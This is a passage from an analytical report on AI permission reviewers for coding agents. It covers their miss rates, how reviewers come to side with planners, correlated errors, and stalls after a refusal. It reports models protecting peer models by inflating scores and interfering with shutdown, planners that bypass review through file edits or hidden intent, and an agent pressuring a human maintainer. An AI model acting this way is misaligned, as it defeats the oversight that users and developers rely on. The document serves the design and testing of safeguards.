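Most of the gap came from the tasks about stored files. When the planner could not find the usual deletion command, it often edited the file where the simulated system listed its objects. These edits accounted for 49 of the 78 misses on those tasks. Ji and colleagues stress that the planner was using the most natural tool it had, not trying to avoid review.

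The reviewer also did badly on the actions it saw. It blocked 29.7% of those outside the key and 31.9% of those within it, so its verdicts hardly depended on whether the action was allowed. Every branch deletion used a git command and reached the reviewer, which still missed 17 of the 22 that went too far. On the riskier prompts, the overall miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but the false-block rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Overall, the planner safely completed 32.8% of tasks with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks.

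Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81.0% with Anthropic's 17%, because they wrote the prompts to be ambiguous and placed forbidden targets next to permitted ones. They ran each prompt once, with one planner model, and the 95% confidence interval is 73.8% to 87.4%. The simulation probably also exaggerates the gap, because editing a local list would not cancel a job on most real clusters. In some projects, though, the files do control live systems.

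Anthropic has changed the product since then. The default reviewer model is newer, certain sensitive files inside the project now go to the reviewer, and one of the block rules covers changes on a shared cluster that affect more than what the user named. But ordinary edits in the project folder still skip review, which is the gap Ji and colleagues found.

### When nobody has stated the rule

Some of those misses may be due more to the prompts than to the reviewer. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba. They set Codex to review commands inside the sandbox too, which it does not normally do. The three reviewers allowed 54%, 93% and 80%, respectively, of the out-of-scope actions that reached them.

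Yang and colleagues then looked for the rule that each of the 143 out-of-scope actions had broken. For 132, the rule appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the planner's tools had returned. For instance, the answer key might allow the planner to delete only the user's own files, although the request never mentioned owners. On this evidence, much of Ji and colleagues' answer key was information that the reviewer never had, although they describe the key as a mechanical application of each prompt's limits.

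Yang and colleagues next added one sentence to each request that stated the permitted environment, owner and component (or, for branches, which ones were protected). They submitted the same recorded actions to the reviewers again:

| Reviewer | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
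| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The Claude Code figures come from only 24 out-of-scope actions, and three rounds of review with the original requests produced 13, 10 and 16 misses. The improvement is still far larger than that variation. Stronger reviewer models did not produce a similar improvement. With the original requests, a stronger model in Codex missed 82 of 84 actions, while the default model missed 77.

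Yang and colleagues also tested whether more information about the targets helped, by running one review procedure with nine models in ten settings. These are the combined miss rates:

| What the reviewer received | Original request | Scope stated |
|---|---|---|
| The request and the tool calls | 58% | 9% |
| The same, plus tool outputs | 62% | 2% |
| The same, plus each target's current owner, status and so on | 59% | 1% |

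Facts about a target helped only after the user had said which targets were allowed. For example, a branch belonging to a colleague rules out deleting it only if the user limited the task to their own branches. This may partly explain why extra context did not help Anthropic's reviewer.

The table also obscures a large effect on job cancellations, where the command often gives only a number. Reviewers who were told the scope but saw no tool outputs missed 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations. Those who also saw the outputs missed 4%. Hiding tool results therefore made review much less reliable, at least on these tasks. Yang and colleagues did not plant hostile text in the reviewer's input, so they could not measure how much protection hiding the results provides.

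A reviewer can also recognize that the user has not authorized an action and allow it anyway. Codex's reviewer rates both authorization and risk. In one round with the scope stated, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions low on authorization and medium on risk, but approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible.

Stating the scope helped the planners even more than the reviewers. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the extra sentence, no planner proposed an out-of-scope action in any of the 384 runs. However, they took the sentences from the answer key, so every one was complete and correct. They did not test the partial instructions that users would be more likely to write.

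### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over what happens. A poorly informed reviewer has mainly formal authority. Similarly, a manager who has the final say but knows less than a subordinate will often approve whatever the subordinate recommends, which gives the subordinate most of the real authority.

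In their basic model, a principal and an agent choose among several projects. With the reviewer as principal and the planner as agent, it works like this:

- The reviewer learns what each option would do with probability *E*, and the planner learns this with probability *e*.
- The reviewer's favourite option is worth *B* to it. The planner's favourite is worth *αB* to the reviewer, where *α* is between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree.
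- Doing nothing is worth 0, and some options are so bad that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing.

If the reviewer is informed, it picks its own favourite. If it is not, it can do nothing or accept the planner's recommendation, and it accepts because *αB* is more than 0. Its expected value, leaving aside the cost of finding out, is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*,

and the planner effectively decides in a share (1 − *E*)*e* of cases. Suppose *B* is 10, *α* is 0.6 and the planner is informed 90% of the time:

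| How often the reviewer is informed | How often the planner decides | Value to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 18% | 9.1 |
| 30% | 63% | 6.8 |
| Never | 90% | 5.4 |

The reviewer has the same formal power in every row. In the second row, refusing every recommendation it could not assess would reduce its value from 6.8 to 3. Ratifying them is therefore the sensible choice, even though it hands most decisions to the planner.

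The reviewers in Codex and Claude Code can't choose a project of their own, but a similar calculation applies. Suppose 95% of proposals are harmless, with a value of 1 each, and 5% are harmful, with a value of −10 each. Approving a proposal blindly then has an average value of 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45, so the reviewer should allow whatever it cannot assess. If it can assess 30% of proposals, it will miss 70% of the harmful ones. If each harmful proposal has a value of −30 instead, the average is 0.95 − 1.50 = −0.55, and the reviewer should refuse whatever it cannot assess.

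In Yang and colleagues' runs with the original requests, Codex's reviewer approved nearly everything, including 93% of the out-of-scope actions and 90% of the authorized ones. Claude Code's reviewer refused more, but it also approved the two kinds at fairly similar rates, 54% of out-of-scope actions and 63% of authorized ones. Stating the scope restored much of the reviewers' real authority without changing their powers.

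In Aghion and Tirole's full model, a principal also has a reason to stay partly ignorant. Learning about projects takes effort, and an agent that expects to be overruled has less incentive to look for good ones. This probably matters less for an AI planner, which has no obvious reason to work less hard because a reviewer may refuse. Their points about overload and urgency seem to fit AI reviewers better. They list both among the things that shift real authority to subordinates, and a reviewer that must answer within seconds, many times an hour, faces both.

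### Harm spread over several steps or agents

A reviewer may judge every action reasonably and still allow a bad result, because limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk of a session. Suppose the reviewer allows any action with less than a 5% chance of causing harm, and the planner takes 20 actions that each have a 3% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one action causes harm is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%.

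Sometimes actions are harmful only in combination. For example, two subagents might be clearing out duplicate files. One deletes the first copy of a report because a second exists, and the other deletes the second copy because the first exists. Each deletion looks justified within its own session. Claude Code's check at the end of a subagent's work could reveal a harmful sequence of actions by that subagent, but here the other deletion is in a different subagent's history.

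AmPermBench hints that reviewers pay more attention to the size of a command than to its place in a larger task. The miss rate was 94.4% for prompts that named a single target and 77.6% for the broadest prompts. Reviewers tended to scrutinize commands that affected many objects at once, but rarely the precise deletion of someone else's branch. Part of the difference came from the mix of tasks, and Ji and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory. If the pattern holds, a planner that deletes ten branches one at a time would be stopped less often than one that deletes them together.

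An action can also cause harm later. For example, a planner might edit the instructions for an automated build and push the change, so that the next build sends a password to an outside server. This does no damage until the build runs, possibly with no agent involved. Under Claude Code's rules, the reviewer must therefore judge such a change when the planner commits or pushes it, based on what it will do when it runs. The user's approval of the push is not enough unless the user also named the later effect.

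### A planner that hides its intent

In the cases so far, the planner was mistaken, overeager or misled by someone else. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Codex's Auto-review does not protect against *scheming*, in which a model strategically hides what it is trying to do. Such a model could make a harmful request look ordinary, or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not see its actions. They call for additional safeguards, including monitoring the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts.

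That reasoning can reveal a purpose that the action does not. Suppose a planner deletes an old log file while tidying a project. The deletion looks routine, but the reasoning might show that the planner is trying to hide a mistake recorded in the log. Anthropic points out that each method can catch problems the other misses. Its reviewer never reads the reasoning, so a model that hides its motives there can still be caught if its action breaks a rule.

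The same text could also persuade whoever reads it, so Anthropic keeps it from the reviewer. A separate monitor can read it without putting the gate at risk if the monitor can raise an alarm but cannot approve an action.

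## How a reviewer comes to side with the planner

A reviewer can have all the information it needs and still be captured, giving verdicts that serve the planner instead of the person the reviewer works for. Nobody has to plan this, and the reviewer needs no motive. There are at least five routes to capture, and any of them could let the branch deletion through:

| Route | What happens in the branch example |
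|---|---|
| Persuasion | The reviewer believes the planner's claim that the branches are abandoned |
| Shared mistakes | Both models take "old branches" to include the ones on the server |
| Tuning toward approval | The developer has loosened the reviewer after complaints about refusals |
| Shared reward | Training gave the reviewer credit for finished clean-ups |
| Favouritism | The reviewer goes easy on the planner because a bad verdict would count against it |

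Each route needs its own remedy. For instance, hiding the planner's prose from the reviewer helps prevent the planner from persuading it, but doesn't help when both models make the same mistake.

### What keeps a supervisor honest

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) describes this problem in human organizations, using a model that Tirole published in full in 1986. An agent does work for a principal, and a supervisor watches the agent and reports to the principal. In Tirole's example, the agent is a worker who makes parts, some of them faulty, and the supervisor is an engineer who inspects a sample and reports how many faults it contains. The principal sees only that the parts arrived, so the engineer can understate the faults.

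If the principal can see every payment between the engineer and the worker, paying the engineer a fixed wage solves this. The engineer then gains nothing by lying, so the principal can base the worker's pay on the engineer's report.

The solution fails once the worker and the engineer can trade favours in secret. Suppose the worker loses a bonus of 100 whenever the engineer reports faults. If the engineer stays silent, the two of them have 100 more to share, so even a small favour makes silence worthwhile. Let *S* be what the principal pays the supervisor and *A* what the principal pays the agent. The supervisor reports a fault truthfully only if

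*S*(fault reported) + *A*(fault reported) ≥ *S*(nothing reported) + *A*(nothing reported).

If the wage is fixed, the two *S* terms cancel, and the condition fails whenever a report costs the worker anything. The principal must either pay the engineer at least 100 per report or stop tying the bonus to the reports. In the simplest version of the model, the supervisor is then so useless that the principal would not hire one. A supervisor is worth more if the principal can later observe something related to quality and base the supervisor's pay on it.

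Tirole thought most of these favours would not be money. He cited the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of two French state organizations, where foremen usually sided with their workers, and managers struggled to get reliable information from them. He also argued that long relationships make such coalitions easier to sustain, which helps explain why organizations bring in outside consultants, rotate officials and rely on impersonal rules.

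A supervisor can also help the agent by not monitoring it. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to include a case where the agent pays the supervisor in advance not to monitor, so the supervisor never has to misreport anything. The nearest equivalent in software is a reviewer that can look up files before it decides but has stopped doing so. The change would be visible in a log of its lookups but not in its verdicts alone.

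### When the reviewer shares the planner's reward

A developer can accidentally give an AI planner and its reviewer a common interest by rewarding both for finished tasks, even though the planner has no bonus to share with the reviewer.

As an illustration, suppose that a reviewer in training gets 1 point if the task completes, 4 points for a correct veto and −2 for a wrong one, and that a veto ends the task. If *q* is the chance that the plan is bad, approving it is worth 1 and vetoing it is worth

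4*q* − 2(1 − *q*) = 6*q* − 2.

The veto is worth more only when *q* is above 1/2, so the reviewer vetoes a plan that it thinks more likely bad than good. In general, if *t* is the reward for a finished task, *c* the reward for a correct veto and *w* the penalty for a wrong one, the reviewer vetoes when

*q* > (*t* + *w*) / (*c* + *w*).

| Reward for a finished task | The reviewer vetoes if the chance of harm is above |
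|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 83% |
| 4 or more | Never |

In every row, the reviewer can estimate the risk well, so a test of its risk estimates alone would not detect a reviewer that had stopped vetoing altogether.

The reviewer has less incentive to side with the planner if the planner can look for a safer route after a veto, as in Claude Code and Codex. If the planner finds one 80% of the time, the reviewer loses on average only a fifth of the completion reward by vetoing. With a reward of 3, that loss is 0.6, and the threshold falls from 83% to (0.6 + 2) / 6, or 43%. Letting the planner recover thus reduces what both the reviewer and the user lose from an honest veto.

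Most reviewers in current coding agents are general-purpose models that receive no reward while they review. But their developers probably also trained them to finish tasks, and nobody has shown how much that training affects their reviews.

### Persuasion and gradual loosening

Persuasion can work even on a reviewer that checks the facts itself. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) examines agents that can inspect the work of other agents they judge. In one case, a judge assessed a reorganized file system twice, once with a cue in its prompt and once without. Both times it confirmed that the other agent had moved all 21 files. But with the cue, it marked the requirement as unmet, based on an interpretation it called debatable, and scored the run 45%.

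The cue made this judge harsher, so the case is not an example of capture. But it shows how a planner's account could sway a reviewer in the planner's favour without containing a false statement, by changing how the reviewer weighs the same facts. Anthropic's reviewer made a similar mistake when it accepted weak evidence of consent.

People can come under the same pressure. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in 2026 that an agent had pressed the human maintainer of an open-source project to approve its code, and that the maintainer had refused.

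Tuning shifts the reviewer toward the planner more slowly. Users complain about mistaken refusals but may never notice a miss. In the earlier example of 10,000 reviewed actions, 10 of them harmful, Claude Code's reviewer would make about 40 mistaken refusals and 1.7 misses. Even if users noticed every miss, the developer would hear about more than 20 mistaken refusals for each miss. A developer who responded to complaints in proportion to their number would make the reviewer more permissive with each release.

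Anthropic deliberately made its reviewer's second stage more likely to side with the planner, and it measured how often the reviewer wrongly blocked actions and how often it wrongly approved them. A developer who counts only complaints cannot distinguish a deliberate change like this from unintended drift.

Training data can also bias a reviewer toward the planner. User approvals, which OpenAI used to measure false blocks, would be riskier as training labels, because people who approve many prompts stop reading them. Suppose tired users refuse only 40% of harmful requests. A reviewer that learned to predict their clicks perfectly would approve the other 60%, yet it would score 100% on a test labeled by the same users.

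### Two checkers that miss the same things

A second checker adds most when its mistakes have nothing to do with the first one's. Suppose that each of two checkers misses a share *m* of harmful proposals, and let *r* be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the two always miss the same proposals. Then

share that both miss = *m*² + *r m*(1 − *m*).

With *m* = 10%:

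| Correlation *r* | Both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% |
| 1 | 10.0% | None |

When a planner proposes a harmful plan by mistake, it has usually overlooked the fault, so the plan has in effect already passed one check. A reviewer that catches 90% of harmful proposals in general may therefore catch far fewer of those its own planner makes.

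A team can measure *r* by giving both models the same labelled cases and counting how often they agree, meaning that both are right or both are wrong. Two independent checkers that are each right 90% of the time agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of cases. If the two models actually agree on 92.8%, their excess agreement is 10.8 points out of a possible 18, a ratio of 0.6. When both models have the same miss rate, this ratio equals *r*.

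*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined this ratio to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for the models' confidence. In its comparison of 130 open models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found much the same in over 350 models. They took the questions that both members of a pair got wrong and counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer:

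| | Helm, 71 models | HuggingFace, 349 models |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 60% | 42% |
| Same wrong answer, if models guessed at random | 33% | 13% |
| Extra agreement if the same company made both | 2.2 points | 6.6 points |
| Extra agreement if both share an architecture | Not measured | 7.6 points |

Models that share a company or an architecture agree more, but most of the agreement remains when they share neither. On the Helm questions, accuracy mattered more than company. A model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with its partners about 5.5 points more often. In one pair, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A team could therefore buy its planner and reviewer from different vendors and still get two nearly identical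 models.

The models in both studies are now old, and a multiple-choice question is very different from a deletion command. A reviewer may also catch a mistake it would have made itself, because recognizing a mistake can be easier than avoiding it. These percentages are therefore weak evidence for the value of *r* for a particular planner and reviewer.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested models from three companies (GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini) on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures could all contribute. But these correlations probably overstate how alike the models are. When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster will have given it a low probability, so their errors would correlate even if they had reasoned independently.

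### Leniency toward similar work

Goel and colleagues also tested whether a model judges similar models more leniently. Nine judges marked the free-text answers of 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%. Across all judges, scores rose with the model's similarity to the judge, with an average correlation of 0.84. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy of the model under review, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65.

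Much of this leniency may come from shared mistakes rather than favouritism. A judge without an answer key compares an answer with the one it would give, so it marks the planner's mistake as correct when it would make the same one. Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used models as judges. Each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially related ones, and underrated more accurate models, because it failed to recognize correct answers to questions it would have got wrong.

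It is less clear whether models also prefer their own style. In an experiment by Laurito and colleagues, five models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of the same product, research paper or film. The same five models had written the model descriptions, so *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) could test whether each one favored its own. The average advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), and the test would almost certainly have detected an advantage of 5 points. The models did share a preference for machine-written text. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77–95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin discloses that he runs a company with a commercial interest in the question.

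Żatuchin's review of other recent work suggests that judges' preference for their own output is small and uneven. Roytburg and colleagues found that only about half of the reported cases of self-preference survived a stricter test. Yang, Hu and colleagues compared 20 judges on pairs of equal quality and found that eight favoured their own output and nine marked it down. The evidence that judges favour their own model family is somewhat stronger. Awuni and colleagues, who never let a judge score its own work, found that judges from four open model families scored other models in their family 3.4 to 8.4 points higher. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), all four judges of customer-service conversations favoured their own family, though GPT-5 did so much less than Llama 3.3 70B or Qwen3-32B.

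A bias of a few points toward machine-written text would change a reviewer's verdict only on borderline proposals. The bias applies mostly to prose, so it would have little effect on a reviewer that sees only the command. Models from different companies share this bias, so choosing a reviewer from another company would not remove it. This is another reason to hide the planner's explanations from the reviewer.

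### Models that protect other models

Some experiments have found favouritism unrelated to style. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as critics whose task, done honestly, would lead to another model's shutdown. In some versions the critic had to score the other model's work, which was poor enough to fall below the threshold for keeping that model running. The critic learned from its surroundings only that the two had worked together before, and nobody asked it to protect the other model.

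All eight models protected the other model. Some raised its scores to keep it above the threshold, and some interfered with the shutdown. They did this even for partners that had been uncooperative, but more often when the record showed good cooperation, at rates of up to 99%. Claude Haiku 4.5 often refused the task openly and argued that the shutdown was wrong. At a fail-closed gate, an open refusal to judge would do less harm than a false score.

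The cause is unknown. One reason for caution about experiments of this kind is that the prompts may encourage the behavior. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind found models in earlier tests resisted their own shutdown largely because the prompts stressed how important it was to reach the goal. Dawn Song, who led the research on protecting other models, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language.

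*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. It also replaced the other AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad score. The four models in this test protected the human about as much as the AI, so loyalty among AI systems is a poor explanation. The critics may have been reluctant to give a score with severe consequences, as a human manager might be. More reasoning increased the protection in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5.

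Most reviewers of actions are in a different situation from the one in these experiments, because refusing one command at a gate does not normally shut down a model. The experiments are much more relevant to a reviewer whose scores decide which model a company keeps. The results suggest two simple precautions: not telling the reviewer what will happen to the planner after a bad verdict, and not giving it a history of working with that planner. The second precaution applies Tirole's argument for rotating supervisors to software, and a reviewer that starts each check in a fresh context already follows it.

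Agents can also create checks that serve only themselves. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* cites METR's finding, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face had set up their own hold, veto and stop conventions.

### Remedies and their costs

**Different model families.** A reviewer from another family should share fewer of the planner's mistakes, but it may also be a weaker reviewer. If the two models have different miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂, the formula becomes

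share that both miss = *m*₁*m*₂ + *r* √[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) *m*₂(1 − *m*₂)].

Suppose that the planner and a reviewer from its own family each miss 10% of harmful proposals, and that their misses have a correlation of 0.6, so that both miss 6.4%. If a reviewer from another family lowered the correlation to 0.3, it could miss as many as 25% of harmful proposals and still do equally well. If it lowered the correlation only to 0.55, it could miss no more than about 11.5%. The small company effects that Kim and colleagues found suggest that the gain will often be closer to the second case, so a team should measure the correlation before it gives up a better reviewer. Using a second vendor also means sending the conversation, and perhaps private code, to another company.

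Changing the reviewer's role or context can help even when the model stays the same, as with the opposed roles in Vijayaraghavan and colleagues' team of agents. However, these changes add no knowledge.

**Separate rewards.** Tirole's fixed wage is no use for training, because a model learns only from differences in reward. The developer can instead set the reward for finished tasks to zero and reward only correct verdicts. In the example above, the reviewer would then veto whenever the chance of harm exceeded 33%, and the developer could move that threshold by changing the rewards for correct vetoes and correct approvals. A developer who kept the completion reward of 3 would have to double the reward for a correct veto, from 4 to 8, to lower the threshold to 50%.

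Rewarding the reviewer for correct verdicts requires someone to determine which verdicts were correct. That is easy when an approved command destroys a database, but hard when the reviewer blocks a command, because the command never runs. If the developer instead judges verdicts by whether the task succeeded, the reviewer and planner in effect share a reward again. Rewarding vetoes heavily without penalizing wrong ones would produce a reviewer that refuses everything.

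**Planted test cases.** A team can mix proposals it knows to be harmful into the reviewer's normal work, then block them whatever the verdict. The share the reviewer approves is a direct estimate of its miss rate, however it came to side with the planner. If it misses 10 of 100 planted cases, the true rate is probably between 5% and 18%, so a team that plants 100 cases a month would only just notice a rise from 10% to 20%.

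The reviewer's test cases must resemble the planner's real mistakes. Khullar and colleagues found that models are most lenient toward actions they have just produced and much less lenient toward fixed examples from another source. If a model reviews its own work in the same conversation, a fixed test set will therefore make it look stricter than it is. Kim and colleagues advise measuring error rates separately for each pair of judge and model, so the team has to build new cases when it changes either one. Even an unchanged setup needs retesting. When Potter's team reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same configuration, its behaviour had changed, possibly because of an update by Google.

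Comparing pairs of cases can also show why the reviewer sided with the planner. If the reviewer refuses a command shown without the planner's explanation but allows it with the explanation, the explanation persuaded it. If it allows the command only when told that refusing it will get the planner retired, it is showing favouritism.

People can audit a sample of the reviewer's decisions, and refusals are the easiest place to start because there are so few. In the example with 10 harmful actions in 10,000, Claude Code's reviewer would refuse about 48 actions, 8 of them correctly. If capture halved the number of harmful actions it caught, total refusals would fall only to about 44, which looks like ordinary variation. An auditor who read every refusal might notice that only 4 were correct, but would need several such batches to be sure.

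An audit of refusals never finds the harmful actions that the reviewer allowed. Searching for those at random is slow, since the 9,952 approvals would contain fewer than two. With a two-stage reviewer, an auditor can instead check the actions that the first stage flagged and the second stage cleared. At Anthropic's published rates, about one in 810 of these would be harmful, compared with one in nearly 6,000 approvals overall.

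## What happens after a refusal: retries, loops and deadlock

A refusal stops one action but leaves the task unfinished. Computer scientists distinguish two kinds of property that such a system should have. A *safety* property means that nothing bad ever happens, for example that no agent deletes a branch the user wanted. A *liveness* property means that something good eventually happens, for example that the clean-up gets finished. If a reviewer refuses every action, the system meets the safety property but fails the liveness property, because the clean-up never gets finished.

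A log can show when a safety failure happened, but it can't show this for a liveness failure, because a planner that has been stuck for an hour might still succeed in the next minute. Designers therefore add deadlines, such as "The clean-up finishes, or stops with an explanation, within an hour", so that a log can show whether the requirement was met. Retry limits and timeouts also turn liveness into requirements that can be checked this way.

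### Three ways to get stuck

People tend to call any stalled system deadlocked, but there are three different stalls, and a detector for one will miss the others:

| Stall | In the branch example | What detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlock in the strict sense | The planner waits to hear which branches are protected, and the reviewer waits for a list of the branches to delete | A search for a circle of parties waiting for each other |
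| Endless resubmission | The planner keeps rewording the same deletion, and the reviewer keeps refusing it | A count of refusals |
| An absent human | The planner asks which branches to delete, and the user has gone home | A clock |

*SyncPlan* (2026), a system for coordinating several agents, illustrates the first detector. It draws an arrow from each agent to the one it is waiting for. If the arrows form a circle, no agent in it can proceed, and a coordinator makes a new plan. This method misses the other two stalls because both parties stay busy during endless resubmission, and an absent user isn't waiting for anyone.

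Strict deadlock is an old problem in databases, where one program locks a record while another waits for it. *CoAgent* (2026) argues that AI agents make it much more common. A database program holds a lock for milliseconds, but an agent may hold one for minutes while its model reasons, and anything else that needs the record has to wait.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, measured how often agents deadlock on the dining philosophers puzzle. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, nobody can eat. When the agents acted at the same moment without talking, deadlock rates ranged from 25% of episodes for GPT-5.2 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that chose at random deadlocked in 13%. Prompting every second philosopher to start with the other fork cut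 Gemini's rate to zero. Three rounds of messages before each move also cut it to zero, but one round left it at 87%.

A planner and a reviewer take turns, so they can't deadlock by grabbing resources at the same time. But even with turn-taking, Claude Opus 4.5 deadlocked in 12 of 20 episodes, largely because it chose to wait so often that time ran out. Choosing actions at random never caused a deadlock in that setting. A fixed rule about who moves next should help more than a more capable model. For example, the software can require the planner to make a new proposal, ask the user or stop after a refusal.

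### Planners rarely stop by themselves

Most of the evidence suggests that even a capable planner does not notice when it is making no progress. In *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026), agents built on a small model were given questions that each needed four linked look-ups. In ten runs without any outside check, the agents reached a limit of 12 steps without giving an answer. In ten more runs without the limit, they called the same tool repeatedly until the model's provider cut them off.

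Agents also seldom recognize that a goal is impossible. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) used 50 planning tasks, ten of which had no solution. Four models, under a range of prompts and designs, recognized this in under 10% of episodes with unsolvable tasks, though they almost never gave up on a solvable one. At least one of the models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, is old, and current planners may do better. A veto can make a task impossible as the user stated it, and a planner that doesn't recognize this will keep trying.

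MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, is a broader catalogue published in 2025 by researchers at UC Berkeley and elsewhere. It sorts failures into 14 types and draws on more than 1,600 records of runs from seven frameworks. Two of the types concern loops: *step repetition*, in which an agent repeats steps without making progress, and failure to recognize when to stop. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) attributes 15.7% of failures to step repetition, the most common type, and 12.4% to not recognizing when to stop.

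Later work suggests that repeating steps is less of a problem than its frequency implies. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) applied MAST to 310 runs in which agents on three newer models diagnosed faults in computer systems. Over 90% of Kimi-K2's *successful* runs contained repeated steps, since engineers often recheck a measurement to see whether a fix has worked. Gemini-3-Flash repeated steps in 71% of its successful runs and 59% of its failed ones, according to *Think Locally, Explain Globally*. Failing to recognize when to stop was much more closely tied to failed runs.

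Sebin and colleagues recommend putting stopping rules and loop detectors in the software around the model. Their figures show that halting every agent after a repeated action would have stopped most of Kimi-K2's good runs. A better test is to count refusals, or repeated actions that change nothing.

MAST's percentages are little help in estimating how often a planner will get into a loop with a separate reviewer. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that step repetition, as MAST defines it, requires a shared process and does not arise when each agent holds its own context. The catalogue also has gaps. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) sampled 50 failures at random from its own collection and judged that 39 fitted none of MAST's 14 types.

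### Whether giving a reason helps

The simplest way out of a refusal is a better proposal, and a planner can make one more easily if it knows what was wrong. *LEANGUARD* (2026) compared bare refusals with refusals that explained which requirement was missing, across five models:

| | Bare refusal | Refusal with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Refused actions that later met the requirement and went through | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
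| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Giving reasons for refusals clearly reduced pointless retries. One small model's average number of attempts per refused action fell from 1.9 to 1.4. The gain in completed tasks could be due to chance. Even with a reason, nine out of ten refused actions never went through, although many of them presumably shouldn't have. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) likewise found that agents often fail to recover after a safety block.

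A refusal can include guidance for correcting the request as well as a reason. In *Environment Steering* (2026), the software specifies which data the corrected request should draw on and keeps the work done so far, so the planner can revise one action instead of starting again. For example, if a planner is about to reveal the wrong patient's social security number, the reply directs it to the record of the patient the user asked about.

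Some of the benefit of adding a reviewer may come from the second attempt rather than the review. *Think Before You Act* (2026) tested this with JevAct, a gate that returns doubtful actions to the planner with feedback. On the τ²-bench airline tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded 50% of the time without the gate and 72% with it. A placebo that sent back every change to a booking once left the rate at 50%. With gpt-oss-120b as the planner, however, sending actions back at random helped as much as the gate. A team that sees results improve after adding a reviewer should run a placebo before crediting the reviewer's judgment.

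### An objection that no plan could meet

A reason for refusal is useless if the planner can't act on it. In one version of VReAct, a judge model decided whether a planner's steps would answer the question if each step succeeded. The judge rejected the plans for all five questions, always objecting that the plan did not guarantee that one thing was the same as another. In two cases it repeated the objection word for word after the planner tried again. Since no plan can guarantee what a search will return, the planner could have gone on rewriting forever.

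After a set number of rewrites, the software dropped the plan and gave the whole question to the agent as a single task. This fallback answered four of the five questions correctly, with the same outcomes as a version without a planner. Over the whole study, runs that carried out a plan got 1 of 12 right, and runs without one got 12 of 15. The judge's refusals therefore helped because the plans were bad, but it would have rejected all the plans even if they had been good.

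The sample is tiny, amounting to five questions because the repeated runs gave identical answers. Afoud and Wu also point out that they can't credit the checks alone for preventing the loops seen in the unchecked versions, because the checked versions also had a guard that answers a repeated action from memory with a warning. Still, the case shows why a fallback is useful and suggests a simple alarm. If a reviewer gives the same objection to two different proposals, the software can stop asking the planner for a fix and send the disagreement to a person.

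When VReAct runs out of attempts at its final answer, it declines to answer and reports which check failed. This meets both guarantees, that it releases no wrong answer and that the run ends.

### What repeated review does to good and bad plans

Requiring several approvals costs liveness, and allowing several attempts costs safety. Suppose five reviewers must all agree, and each wrongly refuses 5% of good plans. If they err independently, a good plan passes with probability

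0.95⁵ ≈ 77%,

so nearly a quarter of good plans come back for no reason.

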